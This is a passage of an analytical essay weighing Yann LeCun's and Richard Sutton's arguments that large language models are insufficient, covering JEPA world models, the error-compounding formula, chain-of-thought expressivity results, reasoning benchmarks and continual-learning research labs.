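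Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot video. They installed the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed none of the data. Given pictures of the goals, the arms could grasp unfamiliar objects, pick them up and put them down. This is impressive for so little robot data, but people had to supply pictures of intermediate steps, and picking up an object is a small part of clearing a table.

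More data and larger networks improved V-JEPA 2 modestly. Increasing the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos raised its average score on six recognition tests by one percentage point, and increasing the parameters from 300 million to a billion added another 1.5 points. Recognition tests may not measure everything the model gained, but nobody has yet shown that JEPAs improve with scale as reliably as LLMs do.

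Assran and colleagues also connected the encoder to a language model with about 8 billion parameters, and the combined system set records for its size on several video question-answering tests. In this system, the JEPA encoder processes the video and the LLM produces the answers. JEPAs might therefore make LLMs more useful instead of replacing them.

The newest result, *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026), comes from Randall Balestriero, who has worked with LeCun on JEPAs, and colleagues at several universities. *LeWAM* trains one model, with about 17 million parameters, both to predict the next embedding and to propose the kind of actions found in recordings. To plan, the model samples several likely action sequences, predicts their results, and adjusts each sequence to bring the predicted result closer to the goal. LeWorldModel instead starts its search from random actions.

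Across ten simulated tasks, LeWAM reached the goal 93.5% of the time and LeWorldModel 50.9%. The difference was largest on Transport, where LeWAM succeeded 83.3% of the time and LeWorldModel 2.8%. LeWAM also made 32 times as many plans per second. Most of these goals were only 25 steps away. When Fu and colleagues moved the goal to 100 steps on four of the tasks, LeWAM's average success rate fell to 46.2%, while LeWorldModel's was 10.9%.

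JEPAs for control are improving fast, at least in simulation. But LeWAM learns its proposals by imitating recorded actions, and LeCun complained in his September lecture that imitation is how everyone else trains agents. LeWAM was also tested only against other small control models, so the results don't show how it compares with an LLM. According to the article that Huxiu republished, Balestriero himself thinks the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the information a JEPA keeps is useful.

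### Language models that watch video

French Tech Journal quotes LeCun as saying in July 2026 that LLMs are "completely useless, essentially" on real signals such as video and industrial sensors. His own work at Meta makes that claim hard to defend for video. The language model that Assran and colleagues connected to V-JEPA 2 scored 84% on PerceptionTest and 76.9% on TempCompass, two tests of video understanding. The combination counts as an LLM with an extra input, because the language model produces every answer. LeCun could reply that the visual understanding comes from the encoder, which learned without any text.

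The same combination did much worse on two other video tests, scoring 40.3% on TOMATO and 36.7% on TemporalBench, although the tests are scored differently. These results come from a small 2025 model, so they are a poor guide to what the best LLMs can do now.

Other researchers in the article that Huxiu republished give LeCun further support. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, finds that LLMs often incorrectly answer questions about spatial relations or physical scenes, such as questions about an uploaded map. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, points out that LLMs were not designed for everyday tasks such as folding clothes.

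LeCun would expect weaknesses in these areas, but the fault he considers fundamental is failing to predict what will happen next, which is different from misreading a map.

### The dishwasher and the teenage driver

LeCun's favourite examples are a ten-year-old who can clear the table and fill the dishwasher the first time someone asks, and a 17-year-old who learns to drive in about 20 hours. In his September lecture, he said developers have billions of hours of recordings from human drivers and still cannot build a car that drives itself everywhere.

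Before those 20 hours of practice, the teenager had spent 17 years learning about the world, including that parked cars stay put and that a child may follow a ball into the road. LeCun would say that this is his point, since those years gave the teenager a world model. But it also means that the fair comparison is with a machine's whole training. V-JEPA 2 was trained in a similar order, on a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot video. An LLM also fits this pattern if it is trained on text and images before its developers adapt it to a robot.

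The driving example has become weaker since LeCun began using it. Waymo's taxis carry passengers without drivers in several American cities. LeCun distinguishes level 4 cars, which drive themselves in certain places and conditions, from level 5 cars, which would do so anywhere. Waymo's cars are level 4, and he is right that nobody has built a level 5 car. According to Leiphone, he also acknowledged that companies such as Wayve are trying to train cars to drive from data alone, but said that the field had not yet succeeded.

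Waymo's taxis are weak evidence about LLMs, because they also depend on detailed maps, laser sensors and extensive specialised engineering. LeCun says such cars rely on explicit world models that engineers built in. If so, they support his view that acting safely requires predicting consequences, but not his view that a machine must learn to do this by watching video. His dishwasher example is now stronger, because no robot on sale can clear up after dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen as a ten-year-old could.

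### AMI Labs

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is based in Paris. According to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*, the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. LeCun is its executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun is its chief executive.

The company's stated timetable is unclear. LeCun told Wired at the launch that the first models would come quickly, but he has also indicated that there may be no product for about five years. In July he told the BBC that the company would refine its model until the end of 2026 and hoped for industrial applications in 2027. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Rabbat, the company's vice president for world models and a co-author of *V-JEPA 2*, said in September that it was in a "research and building phase" and would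 not discuss products.

FutureSearch found that AMI has so far published formal papers on JEPAs, but no model weights or demonstrations. The company also has an exclusive partnership with Nabla, a healthcare company, to build medical agents on AMI's world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in late May showed that current models remain brittle. AMI is less than a year old, so it is early to expect much more, but the earliest end date of LeCun's prediction is 13 months away. FutureSearch still gives a world model about a one-in-five chance of beating the leading LLMs on a recognised benchmark before 2028.

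AMI Labs' plans do not require LLMs to disappear. French Tech Journal reports that at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July, LeCun described uses in places such as power plants and drug factories, whose operators need to predict how a physical process will respond to a changed setting. AMI Labs could do very well there without replacing chatbots. According to FutureSearch, LeBrun told TechCrunch in July that world models complement LLMs and do not replace them. In September, LeCun was still advising an audience of computer-vision researchers to stop working on LLMs.

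LeBrun's statement rules out the strongest reading of the Davos prediction, that nobody will use LLMs at all. It is compatible with the qualified reading if the world model makes the plans and the LLM only handles the conversation. But suppose the LLM makes the plans and uses a world model as a tool for working out physical details. Then LeCun will have been wrong, even if his own company supplied the world model, because LLMs will still be the central component.

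## The argument that errors accumulate and models cannot reason or plan

LeCun also has an older argument against LLMs, which needs no claim about video or the physical world. It concerns their way of writing one token at a time. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, uses e for the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

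P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. According to the slide, LLMs are therefore "doomed" and the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so each token carries the same risk of error whatever came before. LeCun called this "a very strong assumption" on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still showing the slide in September 2025, with the words "assuming independence of errors" added. The formula also assumes that the model can never undo an error, a more important assumption that isn't on the slide.

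### What correction changes

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests an alternative in which the model is either on track or off track. At each token, a model that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and one that is off track recovers with probability r. As the answer gets longer, the chance of being on track approaches r/(e + r). LeCun's formula is the special case in which r is zero.

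The rates in this table are made up, but they show how much recovery matters.

| Chance of error per token | Chance of recovery per token | On track after 100 tokens | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 1% | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 20% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

If errors become ten times rarer, the chance of a correct answer still falls toward zero, but over answers ten times as long. If the model has even a small chance of recovering from errors, the chance of a correct answer no longer falls toward zero.

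A program that checks each step can make recovery almost certain. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without corrections, it would get the whole proof right about once in 1.4 billion attempts. Now suppose that Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, rejects each wrong step, and the model gets up to five tries at each step. It would then complete the proof 99.8% of the time. Real proofs are harder because a valid step can still lead nowhere, and the model then has to go back further.

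Models can also correct themselves without a checker. A comment in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model writing out its reasoning can reach a wrong intermediate answer and later correct it. The probability of error then falls as the text gets longer, which cannot happen under LeCun's formula.

LeCun could make errors irreversible by definition, by counting only tokens after which no correct answer is possible. But hardly any token would count while the model can still write "that was wrong" and start again. So e would be far smaller than the rate of ordinary mistakes, and the formula would no longer predict failure at the lengths people care about.

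The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only some tokens are decisive, and cite a study in which about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context. If 90 tokens out of 1,000 each carry a 1% risk of error and the rest carry none, the answer is correct 40% of the time, compared with once in 23,000 attempts if every token carried that risk. The chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length if the share of decisive tokens stays at 9%. Arbuzov and colleagues expect the share to shrink in longer texts, but they have not measured this.

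*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) presents a newer version of the argument but keeps its most important assumption, that later tokens never reduce an output's distance from a correct one. For code, it suggests measuring this distance by the number of failed tests. But programmers routinely reduce that number by adding lines. In Python, for instance, a corrected definition of a function later in a file replaces the faulty one above it.

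World models such as JEPA also accumulate errors when a planner chains many of their predictions together. The planner limits these errors by observing the real scene again after each action. The formula describes a real risk for any system that runs for a long time without feedback, whether or not it generates tokens.

### How much computation fits into one token

In a second formal argument, LeCun told Fridman that reasoning in LLMs is very primitive because they spend a constant amount of computation on each token. A hard question therefore gets no more computation than an easy one if the answers are the same length. In Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs* (2024), he contrasted this fixed number of steps with reasoning, which involves searching among possible answers for as long as the problem requires.

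Suppose five different cups stand in a row and a transformer must work out their final order from a list of swaps, such as "second and fifth". If it has 60 layers and must answer at once, it gets 60 rounds of computation, whether the list has 50 swaps or 50,000. It can combine neighbouring swaps in parallel, but as far as anyone knows, the number of rounds it needs still grows with the length of the list. The task becomes easy if the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, because each new line then depends only on the previous line and one swap.

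In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved how much writing out intermediate steps adds to what transformers can compute. They compared transformers with classes of problems grouped by difficulty. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with a moderate number of simple gates, including gates that output the majority value of their inputs. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

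| Tokens written before answering, for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including the cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To work out the next step, the transformer uses attention to add up the earlier moves and find the machine's position on the tape. It then looks up the token for the machine's latest step at that position and reads the symbol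 written there. The transformer therefore needs about t tokens to imitate a machine that runs for t steps.

The limits in the table depend partly on unproved conjectures. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note that nobody has even proved that TC⁰ and P differ. They also report a tighter result for short chains of thought: about log n tokens do not take a transformer beyond TC⁰.

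We can conclude less from these theorems about the models people use. Merrill and Sabharwal chose suitable weights by hand, for an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified network. If no weights can solve a problem, training cannot help, but training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Merrill and Sabharwal make this point, and three years later Kolaitis and Sengupta still called the link to trained models a central challenge. The theorems also allow the model a very large number of tokens, which could require too much computation in practice.

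LeCun is right about a single token, but his conclusion does not follow for a model that can vary how much text it generates. A model with 60 layers that generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning passes information through up to 600,000 layers in sequence. OpenAI's o1 brought long chains of thought into commercial use a month before LeCun spoke to Shaastra.

### Long puzzles and long sums

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested how well trained models use these extra steps. They gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The team took 25 samples per model at each size, allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet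 and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. Models began to fail at eight disks, or 255 moves, and accuracy fell to zero on larger puzzles. Reasoning models could solve harder puzzles than their ordinary versions, but their accuracy also fell to zero eventually. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. On two of the puzzle types, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same size.

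*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the test measured the ability to write out long answers more than reasoning. Several models were very accurate, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, when asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Writing out all 32,767 moves, at perhaps five tokens each, would take about 164,000 tokens, far over the token limit.

This is a good objection to the results on the largest puzzles, but it doesn't explain the failures on smaller ones. A ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, or about 5,000 tokens, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often made its first mistake around move 100. The puzzle is also a textbook programming exercise, so a model could write the program from memory. The *Comment* describes its tests as preliminary.

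Neither the typing objection nor LeCun's formula explains why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people share a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With three pairs, the puzzle takes only 11 moves, but the model's solutions went wrong after about four. A constant error rate cannot account for 100 correct moves in one puzzle and four in another. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of larger river crossings. If so, the model would have failed more because the problem was unfamiliar than because it was long.

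Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed planning from the test. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. When models had to answer directly, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

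To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. LeCun's formula is too optimistic here, because past errors made new ones more likely. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers. Another possible reason is that the system removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started its reasoning afresh each time.

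They also measured how many additions a model could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before answering, managed six at most, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 managed more than 100. The maximum was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5.

Sinha and colleagues then turned LeCun's formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability p and corrects nothing, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

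H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate has the same chance at about 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a test of single questions, lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. By the same formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to roughly one error in 10,000 steps. The formula implies that LLMs are doomed only if their error rate stops falling at some level, and LeCun gives no reason why it should.

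Adding numbers is a narrow test, and a network can do much of it in parallel, so 2,176 additions are not equivalent to an argument with that many steps. Real tasks also allow more kinds of error and more chances to correct them. But newer models have also gone well beyond these 2025 results on realistic work. By November 2026 the best could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week, which would be practically impossible with a 1% risk of a permanent error at every token.

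### Reasoning in mathematics

At Harvard in 2024, LeCun listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things LLMs are not good for. His doubt about mathematics has aged badly.

OpenAI says that one of its internal models generated the proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem that the company disclosed in September 2026, and that GPT-6 Astra formalised and checked it. Checking can only reject wrong steps, so the first model had to produce the steps itself, and it is hard to describe that as anything but reasoning.

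Long proofs are also a hard case for LeCun's formula. If a proof takes 100,000 tokens to write, a model that cannot correct its errors would need an error rate below about one in 144,000 tokens to have an even chance of writing it without a mistake. A model that finds and repairs its mistakes can make far more of them and still produce a correct proof.

Training evidently taught R1 to make good use of written steps, given the gap that Sinha and colleagues found between it and DeepSeek-V3. This partly answers the question that Merrill and Sabharwal left open. But success at sums and proofs does not show that LLMs can reason as well about everything else, and LeCun now bases his case on the difference between mathematics and other subjects.

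### Search in a mental model

In a conversation published by Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, LeCun said that reasoning is a kind of search, in which a mind tries out possibilities in an internal model, and that LLMs have no such model to search. He called chain of thought "a very, very inefficient way" of making a token predictor approach reasoning. He accepted that LLMs work well in mathematics and programming, but considered these special cases because reasoning in those fields consists of manipulating symbols.

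Calling chain of thought inefficient is a weaker claim than saying that LLMs cannot reason. It could still support the prediction that LLMs will be displaced, since customers would switch to a system that reasoned equally well at a hundredth of the cost. It does little to show that LLMs are insufficient for general intelligence, because an inefficient method can still succeed. The claim that LLMs cannot search is also hard to defend. A model that tries one lemma, finds that it fails and goes back to try another is searching, even if it does so in written symbols.

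His point about mathematics and code is better. The rules of mathematics make mistakes easy to find, even though people can follow them for decades without finding a proof. Lean can reject a bad step in seconds, and the model can try again without losing anything. In the terms of the earlier table, mathematics has an unusually high rate of recovery. A robot that drops a glass cannot undo the mistake, and a manager who hires the wrong person may not find out for a year. LeCun's old formula fails for proofs, but it could still be roughly right for work where mistakes are hard to undo or slow to show.

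LeCun's favourite example of planning is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. The traveller divides it into getting to the airport and catching a plane, then divides getting to the airport into reaching the street and finding a taxi, and so on down to the movements of standing up. He told Fridman in 2024 that an LLM could produce the upper levels of such a plan if it had trained on similar ones, but could not handle the levels that words don't describe. He added that nobody knew how to train any AI system to learn the right levels for itself.

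Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, argued against LeCun in a debate reported by The Decoder. He compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule produced complicated abilities. He also pointed out that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers have found pathways for arithmetic inside models that nobody programmed. LeCun could accept these points and still object that the evidence comes only from mathematics.

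LeCun and Brown would make different predictions about long tasks with no automatic checker. Suppose a model completes half of the tasks of a given length. If its errors are independent and permanent, it should complete a quarter of tasks twice as long and a sixteenth of tasks four times as long, and extra time to think should not help much. If it notices and repairs its mistakes, its success rate should fall more slowly and might level off. Miranda proposes fitting both curves to real systems, but has not yet reported results, and the proposal covers only models that work with a checker. It would be more useful to test models on work where feedback comes late and mistakes cost money, such as running a laboratory for a month. METR's finding that models could not design useful evaluations slightly supports LeCun, but it comes from a single task.

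Testing LeCun's claim about inefficiency requires a direct comparison. Researchers could give an LLM and a planner with a world model the same unfamiliar machine to operate, the same information about it and the same limit on computation. If the planner reached the goal with far less computation, and kept its lead as the plans grew longer, LeCun would have evidence that LLMs plan inefficiently and that a world model helps. If the LLM did as well by writing out its options, he would have to explain what the world model adds.

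## The argument that intelligence must learn from its own experience

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, thinks a system is intelligent only if it keeps learning while it acts. If an LLM and a planner with a world model operated the same unfamiliar machine, he would want to know whether either improved with practice. LLMs don't learn while they act, because developers stop changing the weights before customers use the model. The same objection applies to V-JEPA 2, which controlled its robot arms with fixed weights.

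The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that Sutton has called LLMs a "dead end" for superintelligence. He made his case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. Patel's summary in *Richard Sutton* says that LLMs cannot learn on the job however large they get, so developers will need a new architecture. On this view, a system that can learn on the job will not need a separate training phase and will make LLMs obsolete. Like LeCun, Sutton therefore holds both insufficiency and displacement, but he gave no date.

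### What Sutton and Patel disagreed about

Sutton said that LLMs predict what a person would say, whereas a world model predicts what will happen. Patel replied that a network could hardly predict trillions of words without some model of the world they describe. Sutton answered that people have that model and LLMs only mimic people. The two kinds of prediction would differ where people are wrong. If most writers believed that heavy cups fall much faster than light ones, a model trained on their text would repeat the mistake. But Sutton's distinction is too sharp, because training text also includes computer logs and laboratory measurements. To predict the next line of a log, a model has to predict what the machine did.

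Sutton also said that LLMs have no goal, so none of their output can be right or wrong. Patel suggested that predicting the next token is a goal. Sutton rejected this because the prediction doesn't influence which token comes next. Patel then asked about reinforcement learning, since a model that wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed that such a model is in some way given the goal of finding a proof. But he considered mathematics a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences of a physical action by observation.

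That concession is large, because a program that passes its tests has also achieved something definite, and so has a robot that picks up a cup. The objection holds for a model that has only been pretrained, but hardly any leading system is still like that. In June 2026, Sutton made the related argument that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. A language model paired with a proof checker avoids this problem, at least in mathematics.

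Patel's main reply was that imitation gives a model a starting point from which it can learn by experience. If the right answer to a problem is three tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a network that guesses at random needs about 10¹⁵ attempts to earn its first reward, while a pretrained model with a 1% chance of giving the right answer needs about 100. Sutton objected that prior knowledge has to be a first guess at the truth, and that imitation provides no truth to guess about. But once there is a reward, training can use it to evaluate any habit, including one learned by imitation.

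Sutton also said that an LLM does not change when something unexpected happens. Patel countered that a model working on a mathematics problem may detect that its approach is wrong and start again. Sutton did not think this was enough. In a later conversation, Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interviewer mentioned that chatbots remember things about their users, and Sutton replied, "Their weights never change."

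Sutton has defined learning more broadly elsewhere. In a footnote to *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) say that a system may adapt to experience by any means, for example "in-context". By that definition, an LLM agent that rewrites its code after a failed test is learning from experience. The disagreement is then about how much it can learn this way and how long the learning lasts.

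### Children, squirrels and the bitter lesson

Patel compared pretraining to childhood, when people learn a great deal by copying others. Sutton denied that imitation is a basic way of learning in any animal. A baby waving its arms has no examples of which muscles to contract. His colleague Khurram Javed later gave the example of a child learning to say "Paris", who can hear the word but has nobody to show it how to move its tongue.

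Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic. Making the bait, finding the seal and preparing the meat safely takes so many steps that no one could work them out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed but called such copying a small addition to trial and error. Patel had also argued that researchers should study what makes humans special, since no other animal makes semiconductors. Sutton answered that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. If he is right, LLMs lack most of what matters for intelligence. But LLMs already do mathematics that no squirrel can, so it is doubtful that a machine needs a squirrel's abilities first.

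Sutton made his best-known argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. It observed that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their systems, and that these systems had lost to general methods that improve with more computation. AlphaZero, for example, taught itself Go without human games and surpassed AlphaGo, which had started from them. Many people read the essay as an argument for scaling LLMs. Sutton thinks LLMs resemble both kinds of system, because they can use enormous amounts of computation but depend on human writing, which is finite. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

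Patel said that defenders of LLMs also expect most future computation to go into learning from experience, and want an LLM only as the starting point. Sutton accepted that this could work in principle. In practice, he said, it had always turned out badly, and he speculated that this was because people get attached to the approach based on human knowledge. Later in the interview, he said that the lesson describes 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70.

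One of Silver and Sutton's examples counts against the pattern. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. Nearly all of its data came from experience, as Sutton would want, but starting with human proofs did no evident harm.

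Javed offers a better explanation of why companies might get stuck. He told Sequoia that a new kind of learner will do worse than LLMs at first, and that a laboratory with a product to sell cannot accept worse results before it gets better ones. This is a reason today's leaders might miss a better method, but it doesn't show that their own method will fail.

### A life as a stream

Sutton's alternative is an agent that learns from one continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards for as long as it exists. All its knowledge is about this stream, for instance that a certain action leads to a certain sensation, so it can check what it knows against what happens next.

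He told Patel that such an agent needs four parts. Perception works out what situation it is in, and a policy chooses an action. A transition model predicts what the action will do, much like LeCun's world model. The remaining part is a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come. It lets an agent learn from a reward that may be years away, by a method called temporal-difference learning:

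error = r + γV(new) − V(old)

V(old) and V(new) are the estimated values of the situation before and after the action, r is any reward received in between, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Suppose a chess program estimates that it has a 50% chance of winning, captures a piece, and then estimates 70%. It has received no reward yet, so with γ at 1 the error is 0.2. The program learns from this error before the game is over. It becomes more likely to make that capture again, and it raises its estimate for the earlier position, perhaps from 0.50 to 0.52. Sutton thinks people who spend ten years building a company learn from signs of progress in the same way.

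Silver and Sutton apply this to everyday software. Today an expert might rate a model's health advice, so the model can never discover good advice that the expert would reject. They call this learning from prejudgement. The health assistant they propose would follow someone's sleep, heart rate and activity for months and be rewarded based on changes in those measurements. People could still supply rewards by reporting consequences, such as whether a cake tasted good, and a user's satisfaction could adjust which measurements count towards the reward. This would help with work where feedback comes late, but the assistant would still have to separate the effect of its advice from everything else that happened in that time.

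The paper is more favorable to LLMs than Sutton's interviews are. According to the paper, the shift to learning from experience may already have begun in LLMs, through training on whether code runs and proofs are valid, and today's technology is a strong enough foundation if developers choose the right algorithms. By July 2026, Sutton was calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and asking for a thorough reworking, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026).

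He and Javed argue that no amount of training in advance could be enough, because the world is far more complex than any system in it. They call this the big world hypothesis. A new employee, for example, has to learn what particular clients like, and no training set could have contained that. They also reject synthetic data, which a program generates for training, because any simulated world is much smaller than the real one. Sequoia's interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and then adjust to real roads. Javed replied that engineers had to keep checking the simulation against reality and correcting the simulation, and that an agent should do this for itself.

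### Why networks forget and why they stop learning

Developers could update an LLM's weights after every conversation, but the model would start losing what it already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network with two weights can show this. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, using the weights (1, 1). It must then learn to answer 0 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training on the new example alone changes only the first weight, which falls to 0. The network now answers the new question correctly but answers 1 to the old question instead of 2.

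The weights (0, 2) would have given the right answer to both questions, and training on the two examples together could have found them. Large networks behave similarly. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2025) notes that networks that forget when trained on two tasks in sequence typically do well on both when trained on them together, so the forgetting is not usually due to a lack of capacity. LLM developers avoid much of the problem by mixing their training data, which a system learning from a single stream of events cannot do.

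Networks can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to distinguish two new kinds of picture. The 2023 preprint reports that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear network. The network did not need to remember the old tasks, so accuracy fell because it had become worse at learning, not because it had forgotten them.

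Their remedy, continual backpropagation, is a small change to the standard training method. A network starts with random weights, so its units behave in varied ways that training can build on. Sutton explained to Sequoia that long training uses up this variety. Continual backpropagation renews it by tracking how much each unit contributes to the units after it and periodically replacing a few of the least useful ones with new units that have random incoming weights. The new units' outgoing weights start at zero so that they don't disturb what the network already does, and the algorithm protects them from replacement for a while so that training has time to find a use for them. The network in the experiments kept its ability to learn, but it was tiny compared with an LLM.

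Continual backpropagation does not cure forgetting by itself. Sutton also wants the network to learn a separate step size for each weight. The step size sets how far one example can move the weight, so weights that support a lot of old knowledge would hardly move. He calls forgetting "totally curable", but he also told Sequoia that he hoped to combine the two ideas in large networks in the next couple of years.

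### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the AI company of the programmer John Carmack, to found Oak Lab in Toronto in July 2026. The lab is named after Sutton's Oak architecture, short for Options and Knowledge. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a 2025 talk, describes a design in which every part learns continually, with separate step sizes and a method for inventing abstractions. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, lists the steps of that method, which a robot might follow by creating a feature such as "the door is open", setting itself the problem of making that true, and learning to solve it. The robot would then learn a model of what happens when it opens the door, and use the model to plan without considering each hand movement.

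BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, and that the lab's ultimate goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed acknowledged to Sequoia that this is impossible with current technology and suggested it might take five to ten years. Sutton assumed that efficiency doubles every 18 months, which gives a tenfold improvement in five years and a hundredfold improvement in ten. At that rate, reaching 20 watts would take ten years even if Oak Lab could already run such an agent on 2,000 watts.

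In the same conversation, Sutton called LLMs an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, and said that language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He gave the figure casually and did not say how to measure it. He added that LLMs might be at risk if Oak succeeded, though he expected them to do well for some time first.

David Silver, a former student of Sutton's who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, has started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue a purer version of the idea. Sequoia, one of its investors, writes in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything for itself, without pretraining or imitation. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest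 seed investment ever in Europe. Three of its new co-founders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II.

Ineffable's plan challenges LLMs more directly than Oak Lab's, because it removes human text from the start. AlphaZero also learned without human examples, but in games with fixed rules and a clear winner. Silver and Sutton admit in their paper that earlier agents of this kind never progressed to open-ended problems in the real world, and that LLMs gained the breadth those agents lacked by learning from human text. Ineffable's plan therefore requires Silver to find another way to give agents that breadth.

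### What LLM systems use instead

LLM developers already have several substitutes for continual learning. The simplest is to keep useful information in the text the model is working on. This can apparently help a great deal. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles when it could keep its earlier reasoning between requests, even though its weights were the same.

A model loses what it learns this way when the conversation ends, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to amnesia. Agents can get around this by writing notes and reading them next time. Notes work well for facts, such as which customer dislikes phone calls, but less well for skills, just as reading a page of advice isn't enough to learn to ride a bicycle. A long record can also do harm if it contains mistakes, as the adding test by Sinha and colleagues showed for models that answered without reasoning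 first.

Developers can also retrain the model often. Javed accepts that the code editor Cursor does a form of continual learning, because it collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and updates the weights in one batch. The large batch limits forgetting. But everyone gets the same update, so a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with thousands of others. Reinforcement learning on real tasks comes closer to what Silver and Sutton describe, since the reward depends on the outcome, but for most models it ends before release.

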